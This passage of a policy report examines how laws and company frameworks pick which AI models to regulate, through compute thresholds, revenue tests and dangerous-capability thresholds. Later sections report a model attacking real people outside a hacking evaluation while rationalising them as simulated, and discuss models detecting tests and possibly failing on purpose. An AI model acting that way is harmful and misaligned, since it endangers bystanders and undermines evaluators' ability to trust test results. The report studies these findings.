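The bill would cover the second company, which the states treat lightly, but still not the first, because a developer has to meet both tests. If either test were enough, the first company, a laboratory without customers, would count as large. The third company is the opposite case, since it earns a good deal but trains its models cheaply.

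A developer's duties would depend on its tier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, all frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a risk framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continually whether they were keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Regulators could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them.

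The federal definitions would also displace the state ones. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A company like the third one in the table would then no longer have to publish a risk framework.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

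### Six named companies and a new name for AI

A rule can avoid thresholds by naming the companies it covers. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

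A list of names shows who has made the promises without anyone having to calculate FLOP or check accounts. It can also include a company such as Nvidia, whose importance to AI comes mainly from its chips. But it does not cover a seventh company that trains an equally powerful model next year, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sign. A list works best for a voluntary agreement among a few firms that already know each other. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. A binding version would probably need a general definition, since a law confined to six named companies would give their competitors an advantage and invite a court challenge.

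On the same day, Trump signed a separate executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes "SI" as the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*) and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

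The new name for AI, "superintelligence", has caused some confusion because AI developers usually use the word for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI". Trump called the new term "much more accurate", but it now applies to simple software as well as to the most advanced models. The change does not affect which models the FRONTIER Act would cover, because the bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute and identifies frontier models by their training compute.

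## How a fixed compute threshold loses touch with risk

The EU and American compute thresholds both date from 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> was about half of that, and the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> was above every model then in existence. A fixed threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time. Since 2023, developers have made their training runs much larger, so more models exceed both thresholds, including many that are unremarkable by current standards. Developers have also learned to get more ability out of each operation, so a new model might match GPT-4 and still be well below both thresholds.

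### More models above the lines

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the EU threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also over that threshold. The list stops in mid-2025, so the total today is higher. Epoch estimates that two of the 33 also exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a figure it labels speculative.

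These counts are rough because many developers don't publish the details needed to calculate training compute. Without them, the institute often estimated compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, but it is too small to change the trend.

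The entries closest to 10<sup>25</sup> include a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is not a leading AI laboratory. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the size of each year's largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other developers' runs will be spread out below the largest much as they were in the past. On current trends, it projects that about 30 models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The estimates range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030,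 depending mostly on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leader. The projection covers only well-known public models and counts a model and its later refinements once, so a regulator that treated each version separately would have more models to deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028.

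Exceeding the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> no longer means that a model is beyond the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) described the threshold as above the frontier and suited to giving a government early notice of models more powerful than any it had seen. Grok-3 crossed it in February 2025, before California put the same number into its own law. If the projection for 2027 is roughly right, a few dozen models from the leading companies and their closest followers will exceed it by then.

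### The same ability for less compute

Better training methods, model designs and data all reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. If the need halves every *T* months, a model that once took *C*₀ operations takes

*C* = *C*₀ × (½)<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

after *t* months. Suppose that *T* is eight months and that a model took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, exactly the EU threshold. Two years later the need has halved three times, so an equally capable model takes an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Its developer could increase the training run sevenfold and still be under the line.

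The eight-month halving time comes from work that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gives their central estimate as a threefold fall each year, or a halving about every seven and a half months. Ho now thinks the fall is around tenfold a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

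| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to halve | What took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (bottom of Ho's range) | 12 months | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2.8-fold (the worked example) | 8 months | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Fiftyfold (top of Ho's range) | 2.1 months | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Ho's best guess is that the compute requirement would fall in two years from the EU's threshold for systemic risk to 10<sup>23</sup>, the European Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose at all.

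No single row is strong evidence on its own. One way to measure the rate is to track how the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, but few models have both known compute and comparable test scores. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, appeared a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly fall continued for a year, the compute needed would drop by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million. Another way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho's version assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption might make progress as much as nine times slower. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, rejects the claims of exponential improvement altogether, though its author admits to having no expertise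 in the subject. Ho concedes that the evidence is poor but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

The causes of the improvement matter to a regulator as well as the rate. Ho suspects that much of it comes from better data, including the outputs of larger models. In an early example of distillation, a small language model kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Catching up with an existing model this way takes little compute, but someone has to train the teacher first. To the extent that distillation drives the trend, the capable models below the threshold will mostly have abilities that a regulator has already seen in a larger model. The danger is then that those abilities spread to developers with no legal duties, not that they surprise the regulator.

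Some improvements help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. If this pattern holds generally, developers with small budgets gain less than the average rate suggests, and models below the threshold improve more slowly than the table implies.

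### Reinforcement learning and inference

The case for measuring compute was originally based on pre-training. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as pre-training compute rises. These laws are much less informative about reinforcement learning, which developers began using on a large scale around September 2024 to train models to reason through problems step by step.

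Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that developers had typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on all later training. With the new techniques, they could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In the article's example, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training stays at $2 million. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

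The EU and California both count reinforcement learning towards the total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one used for pre-training. A total that counts them equally would then be a weaker measure of the model's ability. The effect may be partly temporary. Reinforcement learning was growing so quickly in 2025 that it would soon account for a large share of training costs, after which further gains would again require much more compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

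Expert advice on which computation to count toward a threshold changed within about a year. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Heim and his three co-authors note that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of its R1 model's compute in later stages of training, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

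The thresholds also leave out inference, the computation a model does when it is used. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning first, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens before answering a question uses about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. It could answer more than four billion such questions before using the 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that trained the model in the earlier example. Even a hundredfold increase in compute per question is tiny compared with the training run, but it may determine whether the model can do a particular task.

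A law could not easily add inference computing to the total, because users and other companies decide how much to use after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier, since developers can trade some of it for inference computing. A developer can make this trade deliberately to stay under a threshold. A low total is therefore weaker evidence of a weak model than it was in 2023.

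### A first filter or a poor proxy?

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, but they defend it as a first filter. They argue that a developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and that the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, which a company that can pay for such a large training run can afford. The alternatives are more accurate but don't suit this first step, because estimates of risk depend on expert guesses about a new technology and ability can't be tested until a model is trained. Compute is also hard to fake, because a cloud provider can check how much a customer used without seeing the model.

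The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, also in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker argued that they are shortsighted because they leave out what happens after training and depend on a stable relationship between compute and risk that the evidence does not support. More compute does not reliably mean more risk. Hooker also warned that the thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that these problems were relevant but that Hooker had misjudged the thresholds' purpose and misdescribed the laws that used them.

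Later evidence supports Hooker's factual claims. GPT-5 outperformed a model that had used more compute, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than most of its leading rivals without clearly outperforming them. Erben and colleagues, who defend thresholds, agree that the correlation has weakened. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model is released, and Hooker does not offer a better one that a regulator could apply that early.

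How much Hooker's criticism matters depends on how a law uses its threshold. In California and New York, 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a fixed test for general-purpose models. If a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations outperformed every rival, its developer would have no duties because of it, and no official could add it to the models covered. Hooker's criticism applies in full to this kind of test, but it matters less because the duties are mostly to publish and report, which is close to the modest role that Heim and Koessler give a threshold.

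In the EU the threshold only creates a presumption, which providers can try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate models below it. An annex to the AI Act lists other evidence for these designations, including the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users. A model is presumed, for instance, to have a high impact on the European market once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. Erben and colleagues conclude that the threshold does not have to be perfect.

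However, both corrections apply to one model at a time. The Commission has to notice a capable model below the threshold before it can designate it, and it has to examine each rebuttal from a provider whose model is above the threshold. This is manageable with a few dozen models but much less so with 300. The presumption also becomes harder to defend. The law puts the burden of proof on providers because a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is probably among the most capable, which is hard to justify once most models above the threshold plainly are not. Hooker's criticism therefore takes longer to apply to the EU than to California, but it grows stronger each year the threshold stays the same.

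### Should the number go up or down?

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on whether the law targets the most advanced models of the day or a fixed level of danger. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced" models in the EU's definition as a group that changes over time, because lawmakers who meant the leading models of a particular date would have given the date. On that reading, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. If the law instead aims to cover every model that can cause a particular kind of harm, the threshold has to fall as methods improve.

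Under the EU's comparison, a model as capable as GPT-4 posed a systemic risk in 2023 but may not today, although it can do the same things. This makes sense if society has adapted, for example because defenders now use better models to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. That reasoning is weaker for a danger that does not fade, such as help with making a biological weapon.

Falling training costs create pressure to raise the threshold. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, universities and small companies can afford training runs that only the largest laboratories could once pay for. Each of them then needs lawyers and testers to comply, and the regulator has more reports to read. Raising the threshold spares them this work, but the models it exempts are no safer than before. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act confuses regulatory burden with risk when it names "increased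 hardware efficiency" as a reason to change the threshold. Cheaper chips make 10<sup>25</sup> operations more affordable but do not change what a model trained with them can do.

The FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise its thresholds to keep up with larger training runs, but not lower them to cover a capable model that needed less compute.

### Who may change it

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission decides for itself when a change is necessary. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators to supplement compute, which partly meets the recommendation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

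Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> because the existing one covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted the regulator to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. The Commission's research service published the study as outside advice, not official policy. By Epoch AI's estimates, the higher threshold would have covered only about two models in mid-2025, too few for this aim. If the projection for early 2027 is right, it will soon cover too many.

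LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission put aside other items, including work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one, although it expected to start enforcing the rules in August. In September, a month into enforcement, Ansari still listed 10<sup>25</sup> as the threshold in force.

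California gave its officials less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state use regulations to update the definition of which developers the law covered. The final act requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, including that of a frontier model, and recommend changes to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can act on them, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect at the start of 2028. At the growth rate of recent years, the largest training runs would be five times bigger by then.

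### Keeping the law current and predictable

The slower procedure helps companies plan. A developer that reserves chips months ahead wants to know at that point whether the law will cover the model it trains. California's department must consider this need for advance notice when it makes its recommendations. Lowering a threshold at short notice could impose duties on a company that had planned its training run to stay below it. Raising one disrupts fewer plans, though it wastes the money companies have already spent on complying. Legislators may also be unwilling to let officials decide which companies a law binds, since setting its scope is much of what the law does.

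Frequent reviews keep a threshold current but reduce this certainty. Heim and Koessler want officials to review it at least every couple of months, which is less time than many training runs take. The EU cannot change its threshold that fast, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. At the rate of recent years, the compute used in the largest training runs more than doubles in six months.

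Lawmakers could avoid repeated decisions by writing a formula into the law. Erben and colleagues suggest a line at a tenth of the largest known training run, or one that follows the general trend. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the first formula gives 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But a company's duties would then change whenever a competitor trained something bigger, and the company could not know the line in advance. The largest run also need not produce the best model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counted among the state-of-the-art models of 2025, took an estimated 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and would have been exempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this by defining frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, but somebody can compare their performance only after training.

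A schedule that raised the threshold by a fixed factor every year would be easier to plan around than either formula, but it would depend on a forecast. Suppose lawmakers had set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and raised it fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs. By September 2025 the threshold would have been about 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, higher than the estimate for any known model, so the law would have covered none of them.

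## "Dangerous capability" as a legal trigger

A capability threshold covers a dangerous model that took little computing to train, which a compute threshold can miss. AI developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, and California and the EU have each written part of the idea into law. But a company's hardware records don't show what a model can do, so someone has to test it and decide what the results mean.

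### From a harm to a duty

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts with a severe harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and identifies how somebody could use a model to cause it. It then defines a "critical capability level", the minimum a model would have to be able to do for this to happen. Evaluators cannot stage an attack on a hospital, so they give the model smaller tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. Like training compute, these tasks are proxies for the harm, but they are closer to it.

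A high score takes the model past an "alert threshold", which Google sets low enough to give warning before the model reaches the critical level. Experts then judge how close the model is to that level. If it has reached the level, Google must add safeguards, protect the model's parameters from theft and write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing the model to the public. If the experts think the model is still far from the level, Google may change the alert threshold.

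If a model scores 65% on a set of hacking exercises with an alert threshold of 60%, two experts can agree on the score and still disagree about whether the model could break into a hospital's computers. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The critical level also covers an ability that nobody has yet used, as does the GGE's "capable of" wording for autonomous weapons.

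### Three thresholds for biological weapons

The three leading American developers each have a threshold for models that could help unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons. The table compares the first such threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's framework, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
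|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Gives meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Provides "uplift" in reference scenarios |
| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
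| Size of the harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not part of this threshold | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The differences matter in borderline cases. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium but doesn't help spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the novice can create the threat, but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. Anthropic describes the people a model might help by their education and Google by their resources, so a rich group of amateurs fits Anthropic's description better than Google's.

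The baseline matters even more, because if evaluators compared each new model with the one before it, every step might look small and no model would ever cross the threshold. OpenAI and Google avoid this by using a fixed baseline from before chatbots were widely used. Testing against that baseline gets harder each year, because there are fewer volunteers who have never worked with AI.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm" has a fairly exact meaning if one takes it literally:

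Δ*H* = *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

Here *n* is the number of people who would attempt an attack, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are each person's chance of success without and with the model, and *h* is the number of deaths if an attack succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people would try, a successful attack would kill 10,000, and the model raises each person's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is 900 deaths. If the model raises the chance only to 2 in 100,000, it is 100 deaths. Evaluators can measure how much better volunteers do laboratory tasks with a model's help, but they cannot determine by experiment *n* or the chance that a real attacker succeeds.

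Anthropic defines its second threshold, for novel weapons, in detail. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy such a weapon. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, the specialists number perhaps a few hundred, and the weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. These footnotes give experts a shared description of the team and the weapon, but they could still disagree about whether a model "functionally substitutes" for a specialist.

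### Cyberattack and the standard of proof

The companies differ more on hacking. A model crosses Google's threshold if it provides enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has no threshold for hacking.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this "pretty vague" and pointed out that AI might make human hackers far more productive before it automates their work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. It can find and build zero-day exploits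 (working attacks on flaws that the software maker does not yet know about) of every severity, without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one has to be.

OpenAI applied this definition in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of tests, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

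OpenAI never had to decide whether Astra had crossed the threshold. The standard of proof determines what kind of mistake a weak test causes. If safeguards apply only once evaluators have demonstrated an ability, weak tests let dangerous models through. Applying safeguards whenever evaluators cannot rule the ability out is safer, but weak tests then bring in harmless models, and the rule covers more models as testing gets harder.

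The duties depend on more than the threshold. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too. When deciding whether to release a model, Google also considers whether rivals already offer an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. A competitor's actions can therefore reduce a company's duties even if the threshold stays the same.

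### California's "catastrophic risk" and the EU's "high impact capabilities"

California considered using the term "dangerous capability" in its statute. The July 2025 draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), applied the term to a model that could do any of four things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct or assist in a cyberattack; commit serious crimes with limited human intervention; or evade its developer's or user's control. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a capability would contribute to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

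The final act lowered the number of people to 50 and dropped "dangerous capability" as a separate term, moving a revised list into the definition of catastrophic risk. It also narrowed the part on cyberattacks, which now covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a power grid and approves each step, the model has assisted in a cyberattack, as the draft required, but the final wording may not cover it. Company thresholds for "uplift" concern this kind of help.

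Compute and revenue determine which developers California's law covers. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which dangers a large developer's published framework must address, and the developer writes its own capability thresholds. The term can therefore have two meanings within one company. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, with examples such as threats to human existence, while the statutory figures are in a separate compliance document.

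In the EU, capability sets the scope of the rules on systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, officials must evaluate "high impact capabilities" with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can base this decision on the model's impact as well as its capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII include how autonomously the model works, what tools it can use and how readily it learns new tasks.

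Because the annex also counts users, a mediocre model might qualify because it is popular, while a very capable model with a few hundred users might not. The companies' thresholds are tied to particular dangers, such as help with building a weapon, but the EU's comparison with the most advanced models is not. Neither Article 51 nor the annex sets a qualifying score for any test. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to learn which models are covered, even if they would have judged the evidence differently.

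The classification has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### What a test can miss

A low score may mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. A model with a 20% chance of solving a hacking exercise has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked and so needs only one success. Google tries to give models suitable tools and enough inference compute during its tests, but warns that outsiders may put much more effort than its evaluators into drawing out a model's abilities.

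Tests also become less useful as models improve. In a capture-the-flag exercise, contestants break into a system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and a later model scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as if each new model could reach the High level. Once models solve nearly everything in an exercise, the score no longer distinguishes a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. Evaluators then need harder tests, whose scores regulators cannot easily compare with the old ones.

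Realistic tests can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, gave AI agents internet access during a hacking evaluation so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In July 2026 one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people outside the test. The institute stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. The new limits protect bystanders, but they may also keep an agent from showing everything it can do.

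### Models that suspect a test

The incident also raised doubts about what models believe during a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

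A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual or hold back an ability. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

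Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. Investigators looked inside the model during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means this belief was connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

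These results cast more doubt on claims that a model is well behaved than on claims about what it can do. A model that solves a difficult hacking exercise has the ability whether or not it thinks the exercise is real. A failure is less conclusive because the model might have failed on purpose, although neither the 96% nor the 43% shows that models do this in capability tests. That possibility makes "we found no dangerous ability" a weaker statement than it was when models could not tell they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

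### Claude Mythos Preview

People disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, though everyone could see that it was large. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, citing a leap in this ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not establish how much better the model was, in practice, at finding flaws. An attacker who can exploit any flaw still has to find one, and a defender with a list of known flaws may be able to fix them before anybody attacks.

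Whether a model that has improved only at exploiting software flaws counts as dangerous depends on the threshold. It might not meet the first test for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires finding unknown flaws as well as exploiting them, but it could still meet the second by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Google's threshold depends on the resulting harm, which better exploitation alone could increase because many organisations take months to install security updates. The July version of Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold.

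A jump of seven months can also support either side. It would give defenders seven months less to prepare than they had expected, which is a good reason to let them use the model first. But it also suggests that other developers would soon have a similar model, so a restriction could only give defenders more time. Anthropic's decision seems reasonable either way, because a temporary restriction does little harm if the gain turns out to be small. A law that permanently banned the model on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

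### The developer and the outside evaluator

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview without proving anything, because the model was its own product. Under its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and a separate trust must also approve. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs.

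Developers know their models best and can act overnight, as OpenAI did with Astra. But they lose money if they find their own model too dangerous to sell, and they can rewrite the definition of a dangerous capability. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August risk report lists changes to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. These revisions may well have been improvements, but under a statute, the regulated company usually could not revise the rules itself several times a year.

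Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why a company might want to revise its thresholds. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI causes progress to double in speed. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Even with these figures, Anthropic has to judge whether the acceleration came from automation or from hiring more people and buying more chips.

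Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and proposes four levels of assurance based on how much an auditor can see. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. An accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model. A company that pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. However, Anthropic's trust can request an outside review at any time.

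### The US framework and the order of 12 June

In early June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a participating company could also share its model with foreign governments. Developers could not look up the threshold, whether it was based on compute, capability or something else.

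Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the basis for a workable system but should have made participation compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rested on broad executive discretion and was intended to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether companies would volunteer models without knowing what they would get in return.

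The government soon used another means of controlling a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said the government's rationale was wrong but took both models offline, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026). It withdrew them for everyone, probably because a company that serves millions of people online cannot easily check their nationality.

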